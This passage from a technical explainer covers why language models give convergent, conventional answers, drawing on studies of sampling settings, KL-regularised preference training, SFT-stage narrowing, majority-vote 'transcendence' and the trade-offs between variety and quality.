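In the invented example from the beginning, "river" had a probability of 0.6 and "thief" 0.2. Top-p at 0.9 keeps both words and adds the next most likely tokens until the total reaches about 0.9, which raises the probability of "river" to 0.6/0.9, or 67%. At 0.8, it keeps only "river" and "thief", and the probability of "river" rises to 75%.

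The size of the set depends on the context. It may contain one token after "The capital of France is" and hundreds at the start of a story. An older method, top-k, always keeps the same number of tokens, so it can exclude good options when many tokens are plausible and include bad ones when few are.

Truncation removes most of the improbable tokens that made GPT-2's random draws incoherent. Finlayson, Koller and colleagues (2023) prove in *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* that discarding every token below a suitable probability threshold can guarantee that every remaining token could really come next. But a threshold also removes legitimate rare tokens, and their method is designed to keep some of them.

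Fortier and colleagues measured the effect of these settings on their fine-tuned Llama model. At a temperature of 1 with no truncation, the most common image made up 30% of the answers on average. This rose to 39% with top-p at 0.9 and 48% with top-p at 0.7. Raising the temperature to 1.2, with top-p at 0.9, lowered it to 28%. The most common image changed only once, when a light replaced the compass as the image for hope.

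Sampling settings can make a noticeable difference, but they can't be the main cause of the convergence in the census, where Parikh requested a temperature of 1 and 95% of the trees were still oaks. They also have less effect on a fine-tuned model. Yang and colleagues compared the strictest and loosest of four settings on science and mathematics questions. The accuracy of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 base model fell by 19% in relative terms, while that of its fine-tuned version fell by only 3%.

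### Small shifts over a long text

A change that looks minor for one token can be enormous for a whole text. Yang and colleagues express this with the branching factor, the effective number of options at each step. If a text has $N$ tokens and the distribution over whole texts has entropy $H$, measured with natural logarithms, then

$$B = e^{H/N}, \qquad \text{effective number of texts} = B^N$$

For choices with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, the branching factor is 2.80. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 reduces it to 2.35. Over 100 independent choices of this kind, that small reduction compounds, and the effective number of texts falls by a factor of about 44 million. The chance of taking the most likely option ten times in a row rises from 1 in 1,024 to about 1 in 66.

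The measured differences between base and fine-tuned models are larger. Yang and colleagues found that base models typically had two to five times the branching factor of their fine-tuned versions. At the start of an answer, the gap was in some cases as wide as 12 for the base model and 1.2 for the fine-tuned one.

The branching factor also tends to fall as a text gets longer, in both base and fine-tuned models. To find out why, Yang and colleagues replaced the text a model had written so far with random tokens. The branching factor jumped, then fell again as the model continued from its own words. A model's earlier output therefore narrows what it is likely to write next, even without fine-tuning.

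These figures count two texts as different even if they express the same idea. For every text that remains, 44 million are lost, but most of those would be rewordings of each other, and a reader might not miss them. A single early choice, such as "river" instead of "thief", can matter more to the reader than dozens of later ones, although it adds no more to the count than any other choice with the same odds.

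## How fine-tuning narrows the answers further

A fine-tuned model is much more likely than its base model to give the same answer twice. Researchers call this mode collapse, a term they borrowed from work on image generators that produced only a few kinds of picture. Parikh traces its use for models trained with RLHF to *Mysteries of mode collapse*, which a writer called Janus posted on the forum LessWrong in 2022. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, from the same year, argues that the standard reinforcement learning objective is wrong for fine-tuning language models because it leads to "distribution collapse". Complaints about generic replies are older than large language models, and Parikh cites a 2016 paper on making chat programs more varied.

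### The target of preference training

Maximising reward alone discourages varied answers. If one answer scores 8.0 and another 7.9, a model gets the highest average score by giving the first one every time. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces this loss of variety to the goal itself, rather than to exploring too few alternatives during training.

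Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from a reference model, such as the base model. The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much the trained model's distribution $\pi$ differs from the reference distribution $\pi_0$:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

It is zero when the two models give every answer $y$ the same probability. If $r(y)$ is the reward for an answer and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty, training tries to maximise

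$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\, r(y) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

Combining the two sums gives

$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*), \qquad \pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\, \pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

where $Z$ is the number that makes the probabilities in $\pi^*$ add up to one. The first term doesn't depend on the trained model, so $J$ is highest when the model matches $\pi^*$ exactly. Preference training of this kind therefore has a target distribution, and DPO aims at the same one.

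Suppose three answers have reference probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and $\beta$ is 0.1. If the second answer's reward is 0.1 higher than the others', that difference multiplies its probability by $e$, or about 2.7, before rescaling. After rescaling, the target probabilities are 33%, 54% and 13%, so a small difference in reward has made the second answer the most likely.

### If raters prefer familiar text

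Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that the people who rate answers favour familiar text, which they call typicality bias. They base this on findings in psychology, for example that people like things more after repeated exposure and tend to believe text that is easy to read. If they are right, the reward has two parts:

$$r(y) = r_{\text{true}}(y) + \alpha \log \pi_0(y)$$

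Here $r_{\text{true}}$ is how good the answer really is, and $\alpha$ is how strongly raters favour text that the base model considers probable. (Zhang and colleagues also include a noise term, but it is the same for every answer to a prompt and cancels out.) Putting this reward into the formula for the target gives

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_0(y) \cdot e^{r_{\text{true}}(y)/\beta} \cdot \pi_0(y)^{\alpha/\beta} = \pi_0(y)^{1+\alpha/\beta}\, e^{r_{\text{true}}(y)/\beta}$$

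The last factor is the same for equally good answers, so their relative probabilities depend only on the power of $\pi_0$. If $\alpha$ is twice $\beta$, the exponent is 3. The cubes of 50%, 30% and 20% are 0.125, 0.027 and 0.008, which add up to 0.16. Dividing by 0.16 gives target probabilities of 78%, 17% and 5%.

This is the same calculation as sampling at a temperature of one third, but applied to whole answers instead of single tokens. It also favours ideas that have one standard wording. In the previous section's example, one idea had a 40% chance and a single wording, while a more popular one split its 60% among three wordings. An exponent of 3 raises the first idea's chance to 73%.

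The bias works as a tiebreaker, so it should matter most for metaphors, jokes and other tasks where many answers are about equally good. However, it can't change how equally good answers rank by probability. If it were the only effect of fine-tuning, the base model's most likely answer among them would always be the fine-tuned model's most likely answer too.

### How strong the evidence for the bias is

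To test for the bias, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a collection of answers that people had rated separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They found 6,874 pairs in which two answers to the same prompt had the same correctness rating, and checked whether the more helpful answer was also the more probable one under a base model. In their statistical model, the odds that answer 1 gets the higher helpfulness rating are

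$$e^{\alpha(\ell_1 - \ell_2)}$$

where $\ell$ is an answer's average log-probability per token. The best fit for $\alpha$ was 0.57 with the base version of Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 with that of GLM 4.5, both well above zero. For each standard deviation of difference in $\ell$, the odds of being rated more helpful rose by a factor of 1.42 or 1.47. When the researchers used all 28,283 pairs and adjusted for correctness, $\alpha$ was a little lower, at 0.46 to 0.49.

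This is good evidence that the raters preferred more predictable answers, but weaker evidence that they were biased. Two answers can be equally correct while one is clearer and better organised, and if clear answers are also more probable, the raters may have been rewarding clarity. The analysis also doesn't control for length. Yang and colleagues found that text usually becomes more predictable as it goes on, so longer answers may have a higher average probability per token, and raters may like them because they are more complete.

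Zhang and colleagues also checked four more collections of preferences using five base models. The models assigned the preferred answer a higher probability than the alternative 54% to 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. These comparisons don't control for correctness, and in one of the collections GPT-4 rather than people chose the preferred answers.

It is also unclear how much the bias would sharpen a model, because the test measures log-probability per token while the derivation uses the log-probability of the whole answer. If all answers are $n$ tokens long, the exponent becomes $1 + \alpha/(n\beta)$. With an $\alpha$ of 0.57 and answers of 200 tokens, it is 1.03 if $\beta$ is 0.1 and 3.85 if $\beta$ is 0.001. Three answers with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20% would barely change with an exponent of 1.03, but an exponent of 3.85 would raise the top one to about 86%.

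Zhang and colleagues' own measurements suggest that preference data are not the main cause of the narrowing. They asked successive versions of Tülu 3 70B, a model fine-tuned from Llama, to continue poems, and scored variety as 1 minus the average embedding similarity. The score fell from 45.4% for the base model to 20.8% after SFT and 10.8% after DPO. SFT, which doesn't use comparisons between answers, accounted for 71% of the drop.

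### A single peak without biased raters

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, start from the same target distribution but don't need any bias in the ratings. They look at the odds between two answers $a$ and $b$:

$$\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi^*(b)} = \frac{\pi_0(a)}{\pi_0(b)}\; e^{(r(a)-r(b))/\beta}$$

Suppose the reference model gives both answers the same probability and $a$'s reward is 0.1 higher. With a $\beta$ of 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as commonly used, the target makes $a$ $e^{100}$ times as likely as the other answer, or about $2.7 \times 10^{43}$ times. A reward model will almost never give two good metaphors exactly the same score, so with a $\beta$ this small, the target will usually put nearly all its probability on one of them.

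When a program marks answers only as right or wrong, all correct answers get the same reward. The exponential is then 1 for any value of $\beta$, so two correct answers keep their original odds. If the reference model uses one correct method 15 times as often as another, the target does too. Training removes wrong answers but doesn't make a rare correct answer more common relative to other correct answers.

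*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) seems to contradict this, since it concludes that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse. Its proof shows that every answer the reference model could give keeps a probability above zero. The target above also meets that condition, but an answer with a probability of one in $10^{43}$ would meet it too, and no user would ever see that answer.

GX-Chen and colleagues' argument explains why a model might settle on one answer, but not why that answer would be conventional. In one of their examples, a common answer has a reward of 0.75 and a rarer one has a reward of 1, and the two are equally likely in the target when $\beta$ is about 0.13. A stronger penalty favors the common answer, and a weaker one favors the rarer answer. Typicality bias would explain why the answer is conventional, because it gives familiar answers slightly higher rewards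 and the training goal magnifies the difference.

GX-Chen and colleagues also trained a small Qwen model to output either 1 or 2, with the same reward for both. Across several values of $\beta$, all but one of the runs ended with the model giving only one number, usually 1, which it had favoured from the start. Equal rewards should have preserved the original odds, so training probably narrowed the outputs more than its objective required. This may be because training reinforces whatever the model samples, so the number it already gives more often is reinforced more often. When the researchers raised the reward for the rarer number, many runs produced both numbers about equally often.

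Standard reinforcement learning reduced variety much less on creative requests. Qwen3-1.7B gave an average of 4.01 clearly different answers per request before this training and 3.88 or 3.96 afterwards, depending on the algorithm. In practice, training usually stops well before it reaches the target, so the factor of $10^{43}$ shows which way training pushes a model, not where the model ends up.

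### Fewer ways to begin

Yang and colleagues measured their most extreme branching factors at the start of answers, where a base model had 12 and its fine-tuned version had 1.2. A branching factor of 1.2 corresponds to a choice between two tokens, one with a probability of about 95%. If these figures held for the first five tokens, the base model would have about 250,000 effective openings and the fine-tuned model about 2.5.

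Yang and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning mostly steers a model toward certain openings, such as "Sure", and that even the base model's continuations are predictable after these openings. Fortier and colleagues' experiment with "Sure! Happy to help." supports this idea. The idea is also compatible with the two accounts of preference training, because the probability of an opening is the sum of the probabilities of all the answers that start with it. A shift toward certain whole answers is therefore visible from the first token.

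The opening of a response matters especially in the One-Word Census, because the whole response is one word. Yang and colleagues offer a related explanation for why reasoning makes final answers more stable, which is that few plausible alternatives remain after a long chain of reasoning.

### Which stage narrows the answers most

The developers of Olmo and Tülu publish a copy of each model, called a checkpoint, after each stage of training. Parikh gave the 96 census prompts to these checkpoints, 20 times each, and counted how often they gave the 105 models' most common answer.

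| Model | Base | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 23% | 54% | 58% | 57% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 25% | 37% | 43% | 42% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 5% | 22% | 19% | 18% |

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) made the largest difference in all three models. The average entropy of Olmo 3.1 32B's answers fell from 3.19 bits to 1.35, equivalent to going from about nine equally common answers to between two and three. The later training stages changed little, and in Tülu they moved the answers slightly away from the consensus.

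Part of the jump comes from the model learning to answer the question at all. Parikh avoids this problem by comparing the probabilities of a few popular answers. In Olmo 3.1 32B, SFT raised the consensus answer's share of these answers' combined probability from 44% to 58%, a smaller increase than the one in the table. The consensus answer ranked first in 68% of the categories both before and after SFT. This resembles the sharpening that Zhang and colleagues derived, but it happened during SFT, which their derivation doesn't cover.

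Karouzos and colleagues found that the training examples affect how much each stage of fine-tuning narrows a model's outputs. They compared several versions of Olmo 3 7B on 15 tasks, including summaries, stories and mathematics, with 16 outputs per prompt. Both the Think version, which reasons before answering, and the Instruct version, which answers directly, went through SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning. This table shows how much of the base model's variety in meaning remained after each stage.

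| Version | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think | 38% | 34% | 38% |
| Instruct | 62% | 39% | 34% |

The Think version lost 62% of the base model's variety during SFT, when it was trained on about 2.3 million reasoning examples from only two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. The Instruct version's SFT used examples from more sources and started from the Think version's SFT checkpoint, so the model had already lost much of its variety and then regained some. DPO removed most of what it had regained. A third group of models was trained with reinforcement learning alone, without SFT or DPO, and kept 93% of the base model's variety. Reinforcement learning therefore doesn't have to cause much narrowing, at least when the rewards are for things like mathematics and code.

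On story prompts, the variety of the Think version's wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80 on a scale that counts distinct phrases, but its variety of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Some of the lost variety on other tasks was harmless, because base models get part of their variety from mistakes. When Karouzos and colleagues looked only at correct answers, 38% of the drop remained on a set of short programming problems and 83% remained on a test of following instructions.

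Switching off the Think version's reasoning didn't bring the variety back. This doesn't necessarily contradict Parikh's finding that most models give less conventional answers with reasoning off, because Parikh compared each model's one-word answers with those of other models, while Karouzos and colleagues compared one model's longer answers with each other.

In random-number tests by Samanta and colleagues, SFT made the model settle on one distribution, and DPO and reinforcement learning then concentrated it further. By the end of training, the probability on the options that made up the top 90% of the distribution SFT had selected was about 43% higher than in the base model for Olmo 2, and 28% higher for Tülu 3. They report that a distribution found in one family's base model can predict what SFT will do to the other family, which might help explain why models from different developers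 agree. Parikh's results for Tülu don't show further concentration after SFT. The entropy of its answers was 2.93 bits after SFT and 3.00 at the end, so the pattern for random numbers may not carry over to trees and tools.

In *The Alignment Tax*, Mingyi Liu instead attributes the loss to DPO. Liu sampled ten answers per question and counted the questions on which all ten fell into one group. In a chain of models built on Mistral 7B, this happened on 0.0% of questions for the base model, 1.5% after SFT and 4.0% after DPO. But this measure doesn't detect a drop from nine groups to two, so it may not have detected a large loss of variety during SFT. Liu's other measure, average entropy per token, is more convincing. It fell from 1.175 to 1.055 during SFT and then to 0.776 during DPO (using natural logarithms), so DPO accounted for 70% of the drop.

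The amount of narrowing also differed between recipes. After the equivalent training, Tülu 3's ten answers all fell into a single group on only 0.5% of questions, compared with 28.5% for the fine-tuned Qwen3-14B. For Olmo and Tülu, most of the evidence suggests that SFT caused more of the narrowing. Liu's Mistral chain is an exception, and no single stage is responsible in every model.

The stages are also hard to separate because much of today's SFT data comes from other models. The sources for Olmo's SFT examples include DeepSeek-R1 and several GPT models, which had already been through preference training. A model that imitates them can pick up the effects of that training before its own preference training begins. A large drop at SFT could therefore still originate in the other models' preference training.

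### Favourites that are not a human average

The word "serendipity" is hard to explain as a sharpened human habit. Olmo 3.1 32B gave it as an answer only after SFT, and sharpening can't move an answer from the bottom of the ranking to the top. DPO then reduced its share from 14% to 7%, and reinforcement learning to 2%.

Parikh searched Olmo's SFT data for "serendipity" and found it in 395 of 2.15 million examples. Some of these show a model using an invented tool that supplies random words, and "serendipity" is the word the tool returns most often, 21 times. Parikh treats this as a correlation. Retraining the model without those examples would show whether they matter. If they do, "serendipity", which 105 models chose 46% of the time, may be popular partly because models learn from text that other models wrote.

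OpenAI traced one of its models' habits to a particular reward. *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that the models had begun to put goblins, gremlins and other creatures into their metaphors. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% and use of "gremlin" by 52%. These are relative increases, so they don't show how many answers contained either word.

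The habit was strongest in responses to people who had chosen a personality called Nerdy, whose instructions asked for playful language. Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, so these mentions were about 78 times as frequent there as in other responses. The instructions explained only part of this. OpenAI compared training outputs that mentioned goblins or gremlins with outputs for the same tasks that didn't. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style gave higher scores to the outputs that mentioned the creatures.

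Training applied this reward only when the model had the Nerdy instructions, but mentions of the creatures rose by nearly the same proportion when it didn't. OpenAI thinks such a habit can spread further when developers reuse the model's outputs as SFT examples, because some of the rewarded outputs mention goblins and training on them makes the next model more likely to mention goblins too. The SFT data for GPT-5.5 contained many mentions of goblins, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

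People don't usually explain things with goblins, so a preference for familiar text wouldn't have made the models do so. The case fits GX-Chen and colleagues' account better, since a small but consistent advantage in reward made an unusual choice common. The result looks much like any other default answer, so someone who saw only the outputs might conclude that the models had learned it from ordinary writing.

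OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 was already in training by then. It never had the Nerdy personality, but it still mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did. OpenAI therefore added an instruction to its coding tool Codex that the model should not bring up such creatures unless they were "absolutely and unambiguously relevant", according to PC Gamer's *After days of speculation over hard-coded anti-goblin bias from OpenAI*.

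## Whether a conventional answer is a mediocre one

Training and sampling explain why some answers become common, but not how good those answers are. When a question has a right answer, the most common answer is often better than the average person's. People who call common answers mediocre usually assume instead that quality falls on a single scale, with ordinary work in the middle.

### How a majority can beat its members

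Suppose three judges each decide 70% of yes-or-no cases correctly, and a mistake by one doesn't make a mistake by another more likely. Their majority is right when all three are right or when exactly two are:

$$0.7^3 + 3 \times 0.7^2 \times 0.3 = 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784$$

So the majority is right 78.4% of the time. With eleven such judges, it is right 92.2% of the time.

The argument holds only if there is a right answer, since otherwise there are no errors for the vote to cancel, and if the judges' errors are independent. If all three learned the same wrong rule, they would fail on the same cases, and their majority would be right only 70% of the time. If each judge were right only 40% of the time, the majority would be right even less often, 35.2% of the time. With more than two options, however, 40% can be enough. If the other 60% of the votes are spread evenly over six wrong answers,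 the right one still wins in a large group.

A language model can produce the result of this kind of vote without anyone organising it. If thousands of such judges wrote down their answers to every case, a model trained on the text would learn to give the right answer a probability of about 70%. At a temperature of 1, it would be right 70% of the time, like the average judge. At 0.5, it would be right 84% of the time. At zero, the most conventional setting, it would almost always be right, which makes it more accurate than the people it learned from.

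### Chess models that outplayed their sources

*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) proves that if every source is equally likely to answer each question, a model that perfectly copies the mixture of their answers gets exactly their average score. Sampling from such a model at a temperature of 1 therefore gives the mean quality of its sources. The model can beat its best source only if a lower temperature shifts its choices toward the majority's.

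They tested this on chess, where ratings measure skill. They trained small models on game records from the website Lichess, limiting each model to games by players rated at most 1000, 1300 or 1500. The models received only the moves, as text, with no board or rules. Each model played 300 games against the chess program Stockfish.

At a temperature of 0.001, the model trained on players rated up to 1000 and the model trained on players rated up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. By the usual rating formula, a player rated 1450 should score about 93% against one rated 1000, counting draws as half. At high temperatures, neither model outperformed the players it was trained on.

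Most of the improvement came from a few positions. Lowering the temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by only about 2 percentage points per move on average, but by more than 5 in some positions. Weak players often play reasonably until they blunder, and if they blunder in different ways, the majority avoids most of the blunders. Even at the lower temperature, the model chose Stockfish's preferred move only 30% of the time, up from 23% at a temperature of 1.

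The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues suggest that the players it learned from were too alike, and they did find less variety in the moves of the higher-rated groups. In their view, a player rated 1000 resembles a 1500 player who makes random mistakes, but random mistakes don't explain the difference between a 1500 player and a 2000 player. A vote works by removing mistakes that only some players make, so it can't supply an idea that hardly any of them have.

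### When the sources share a misconception

Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, repeated the test with facts about fictional people and places, which no model could have learned beforehand. They simulated experts who wrote short texts, then trained GPT-2 on those texts. With 100 experts who each knew 20% of the facts and made random errors about the rest, the model answered more than 80% of the questions correctly at a temperature of zero. At a temperature of 1, it did about as well as a single expert.

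Real people often share misconceptions, and then a majority vote fails. But Abreu and colleagues show that a model can still beat its sources if people write more about what they know. Take a lawyer and a cryptographer who are each right 90% of the time in their own field and 50% of the time in the other's. Each averages 70% over both fields. If each writes 80% of the text about their own field, a model that copies this text at a temperature of 1 is right

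$$0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.82$$

or 82% of the time. The most common answer in the training text can therefore be better than the most common opinion, because the people who write about a subject tend to know more about it than the people who don't.

In a harder test, each question required two facts, and no single expert knew both. A small Llama model answered 34% of the questions correctly, and more than 60% when it wrote out the intermediate step. A simple guessing rule answered 20% correctly.

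### Mathematics that almost nobody could do

Majority voting can't explain the best results of current models, because they solve some problems that no crowd of people has answered. FrontierMath, a benchmark from the research group Epoch AI, consists of unpublished problems. Mathematics professors and postdocs wrote most of the problems in its hardest section, Tier 4. Each spent weeks on a question in their own field and turned the result into a problem whose answer a program can check.

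When Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath Tier 4 in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%. In 2026, Epoch AI corrected 12 of the 50 problems and removed 7. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the revised set, according to henry's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), an article for the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI. The model also solved the one problem no AI had solved before. Jay Pantone, who wrote that problem, said earlier models had looked for numerical shortcuts, while GPT-6 Astra's solution was close to Pantone's own.

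GPT-6 Astra gave the most common answer 65% of the time in the One-Word Census, but a model that gives conventional answers about trees and tools can still be excellent at mathematics. A likely reason is that developers can reward a model for every correct answer to a mathematics problem, even if that answer is rare in human text.

The quality of a proof's writing is harder to check, and models do worse at it. In October 2026, First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI on research mathematics, had thirty experts grade solutions to ten problems. ProofCouncil, a system built on GPT-6 Astra, solved nine of them. But the experts found the writing generally weak, and a third of ProofCouncil's answers got negative average scores. A model can solve a problem that most mathematicians could not and still explain the proof badly.

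### When predictability is the fault

For some tasks, an answer can be good on its own but bad if given every time. Rock is as good a move as paper or scissors, but a player who always chooses rock will lose to anyone who notices.

In *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, West and Potts (2025) compared the base version of Llama 3.1 with four fine-tuned versions on tasks of this kind. When asked for a random whole number from 0 to 10, the fine-tuned models strongly favoured 7. The base model also chose 7 most often, but by a much smaller margin. When asked for ten numbers at once, the fine-tuned models most often gave ten different ones. Random draws would do that only about once in 650 attempts, so the models had picked up a common human misconception about what randomness looks like.

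The models also played rock-paper-scissors and a hiding game against a program that could see the probability of each move and chose the best reply. This table shows the results for the 70-billion-parameter models.

| Version of Llama 3.1 70B | Rock-paper-scissors, won | Rock-paper-scissors, lost | Hiding game, won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 34% | 49% | 76% |
| Tülu 3 after SFT | 26% | 48% | 53% |
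| Tülu 3 after all stages | 22% | 56% | 33% |
| Meta's own assistant | 17% | 67% | 31% |
| Perfectly random play | 33% | 33% | 86% |

A human opponent can't read a model's probabilities, so a model would lose less than this in an ordinary game. A model that can run code could also avoid the problem by using a random-number generator. But the same weakness matters wherever an answer loses value once others can guess it, as a password does.

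### Original poems and pleasant ones

West and Potts also had people compare four-line poems about coffee, sleep, the weather and smartphones. The base model, the finished Tülu 3 and Meta's assistant each wrote five poems on each topic. In separate sets of comparisons, readers chose which poem was more original, which was more pleasant and which they preferred.

On each of the four topics, the base model wrote the most original poem but never the most pleasant one. The most original coffee poem is about adenosine and receptors in the brain, while one of the fine-tuned models called coffee "a soothing friend". Readers preferred a fine-tuned model's poem on three of the four topics. Across the poems, preference correlated at 0.34 with pleasantness and −0.08 with originality.

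Whether the fine-tuned poems are mediocre depends on which of these judgments counts. West and Potts suspect that popular preference is a poor guide to artistic merit, which is reasonable, but an original poem isn't necessarily good either. A correlation of −0.08 is close to zero, so the readers ignored originality more than they disliked it. The experiment was also small, with 60 poems and 60 comparisons for each topic and question.

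The results suggest how preference training could make poetry blander without making it less popular. If raters reward pleasantness and are indifferent to originality, training will produce pleasant poems, even without the typicality bias described earlier.

### Counting only the good outputs

A base model's variety is worth less if much of it is unusable. Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, therefore measured variety among good outputs only. In its simplest form, their measure is

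$$\frac{\text{number of different valid outputs}}{\text{number of all outputs}}$$

Suppose a base model writes 32 programs, of which 8 work and all 8 do different things. It scores 25%. If a fine-tuned model writes 24 working programs that do only 12 different things, it scores 37.5%, although half of its working programs are duplicates. (These figures are invented.)

Shypula and colleagues gave models 108 programming tasks that specified the input but left open what the program should do. A program was valid if it ran without errors and returned something for every test input, and two programs counted as the same if they always returned the same outputs. Preference-trained models produced more distinct valid programs than either base models or models that had only been through SFT. Their valid programs were more repetitive than those of the SFT models, but they wrote enough additional valid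 programs to make up for it.

The preference-trained models also came out ahead on 100 story prompts, but this result is less certain because a language model, GPT-4.1 mini, judged both the quality of the stories and their similarity. The score for a pair of stories was

$$\text{quality}_1 \times \text{quality}_2 \times (1 - \text{similarity})$$

Two strange stories, each rated 0.4 for quality and with a similarity of 0.2, would score 0.13. Two polished stories, each rated 0.8 and with a similarity of 0.6, would score 0.26, even though they are much more alike. The result depends heavily on how the judge rates quality, and a judge that favours polished, conventional prose would give the preference-trained models an advantage. Without the adjustment for quality, the preference-trained models' stories were far less varied than those of the base models.

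This doesn't contradict the poetry experiment. West and Potts kept sampling until each model had produced 20 poems of the right length, and their contests rewarded the best poem. A base model's failures therefore had little effect on its results, whereas Shypula and colleagues' measure counts every failure. A base model may be better for someone willing to read fifty drafts to find one surprising poem, but a fine-tuned model is probably better for someone who will read only three.

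### Where people's tastes differ

Developers use automated judges to train models, so the reliability of these judges matters beyond this one study. Jiang and colleagues tested them against 31,250 human ratings of answers to 50 open-ended requests. For 18,750 ratings, people scored a single answer from 1 to 5, and for the other 12,500 they compared two answers. Twenty-five people rated each answer or pair, so the data show how much people disagreed as well as their average opinion.

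Human raters often disagreed about which of two answers was better. Jiang and colleagues compared the average human ratings with scores from 6 reward models, 4 language models acting as judges and 56 language models whose scores were based on the probability they assigned to each answer. The automated scores matched the human averages less well for answers that people disagreed about, and for answers of similar quality.

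Some of this drop would occur even if the judges were equally accurate everywhere. If a judge's score is the human average plus random noise that varies just as much, its correlation with that average is 0.71. Among answers whose human averages vary half as much, the correlation is only 0.45, because the noise is now large compared with the differences the judge has to detect. The results therefore don't show that automated judges are especially bad at matters of taste. Their scores are still least informative when several answers are about equally good, and training can turn small differences in those scores into a strong preference for one answer.

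Averaging the ratings also hides differences between readers. Suppose a model could answer a request for a wedding toast in three ways. Every reader rates the conventional toast 3.6 out of 5. Half the readers rate a sarcastic toast 5 and a sentimental one 2, and the other half do the reverse, so both toasts average 3.5. A model trained on average ratings would learn to give the conventional toast, even though every reader would have liked one of the others much more. It is fair to call the conventional answer mediocre in this case, but Jiang and colleagues' data don't show how often models' default answers are like this.

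### Which tasks suffer

A conventional answer is usually good when the question has a right answer and the sources make different errors, or when people who know the subject wrote most of the text about it. It is mediocre or worse when the sources share a misconception, when others can exploit its predictability, or when the reader wanted to be surprised. Conventional cover letters, summaries and recipes mostly fall in between. They do their job, though a reader with particular tastes could often have had something better.

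Many requests contain more than one of these tasks. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (Dhingra, 2026) gives the example of someone who asks how to manage severe chronic pain. A model should give the same facts about drug interactions and the same warnings about dangerous doses every time, but it should also offer a range of treatments, such as medicines and therapy. If it always recommended the most common treatment, the advice could be accurate and still fail a patient for whom that treatment doesn't work.

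## Whether the missing variety can be recovered

When a model never gives an uncommon answer, it may have lost the ability to produce it, or it may still have that ability but not use it. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026), 300 requests for a single travel destination produced only two different places, while one request for a set of destinations with probabilities produced about 35. At least in this case, the model could still produce uncommon answers that it didn't give when asked for a single destination.

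The stated probabilities can also be fairly realistic. *CogGym* (2026) gave Gemini 3.1 Pro experiments that people had also taken. It compared the distribution of people's answers with the model's prediction of that distribution and with ten of the model's own answers. On text experiments, the median divergence from the human distribution was 0.11 for the prediction and 0.29 for the model's own answers (lower is closer). Ten answers give only a rough picture of a distribution, which probably explains part of the gap.

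If the uncommon answers are still available, a remedy that doesn't retrain the model should be able to bring them out.

### Raising the temperature

A temperature above 1 makes unlikely tokens more likely, both good and bad. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 95% to one metaphor, 0.9% to each of five good alternatives, and the remaining 0.5% to 50,000 unsuitable tokens combined.

| Temperature | Favourite | Five good alternatives | Unsuitable tokens |
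|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 4.5% | 0.5% |
| 1.5 | 43% | 10% | 48% |
| 2 | 6% | 3% | 92% |

In this example, no temperature gives the good alternatives more than about 11% in total, because the unsuitable tokens are so numerous.

In *Is Temperature the Creativity Parameter of Large Language Models?*, Peeperkorn, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2024) tested the popular idea that temperature controls creativity. They had Llama 2 respond to "Write a story" at seven temperatures from almost 0 to 2, sampling each token from the 50 most probable. Thirty-six people rated 31 of the stories, judging novelty against the story the model wrote when it always took the most probable token. For each increase of 1 in temperature, novelty rose by about 0.3 points on a five-point scale, and difficulty in following the story rose by about 0.2.

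Peeperkorn and colleagues describe temperature's link with novelty as weak and its link with incoherence as moderate. They base this on the variation explained by their whole statistical model, which includes differences between raters. The two slopes are similar in size, and both are only just statistically significant. A comparison of 100 stories per temperature was more informative. High-temperature stories were seldom much further in meaning from the most probable story than low-temperature ones, so a higher temperature mainly raised the chance of finding variety in a small sample.

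Later tests also found a limit to raising the temperature. *Measuring LLM Novelty As The Frontier Of Original And High-Quality Output* (2025) varied the temperature of an Olmo base model from 0.5 to 2. Novelty, which in this study requires both originality and quality, rose at first and then fell as the writing deteriorated. The best temperature depended on the task. *Before and After Temperature* (2026) measured the deterioration in Llama 3.1 8B, where a temperature of 1.5 moved about 13 percentage points of probability away from the tokens that had originally made up the top 90%. In a 100-token text, that means about 13 more tokens that were originally improbable.

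### The dispute over min-p

Min-p sampling is meant to make high temperatures usable. It keeps a token only if its probability is at least a set fraction $m$ of the most probable token's:

$$p_i \ge m \cdot \max_j p_j$$

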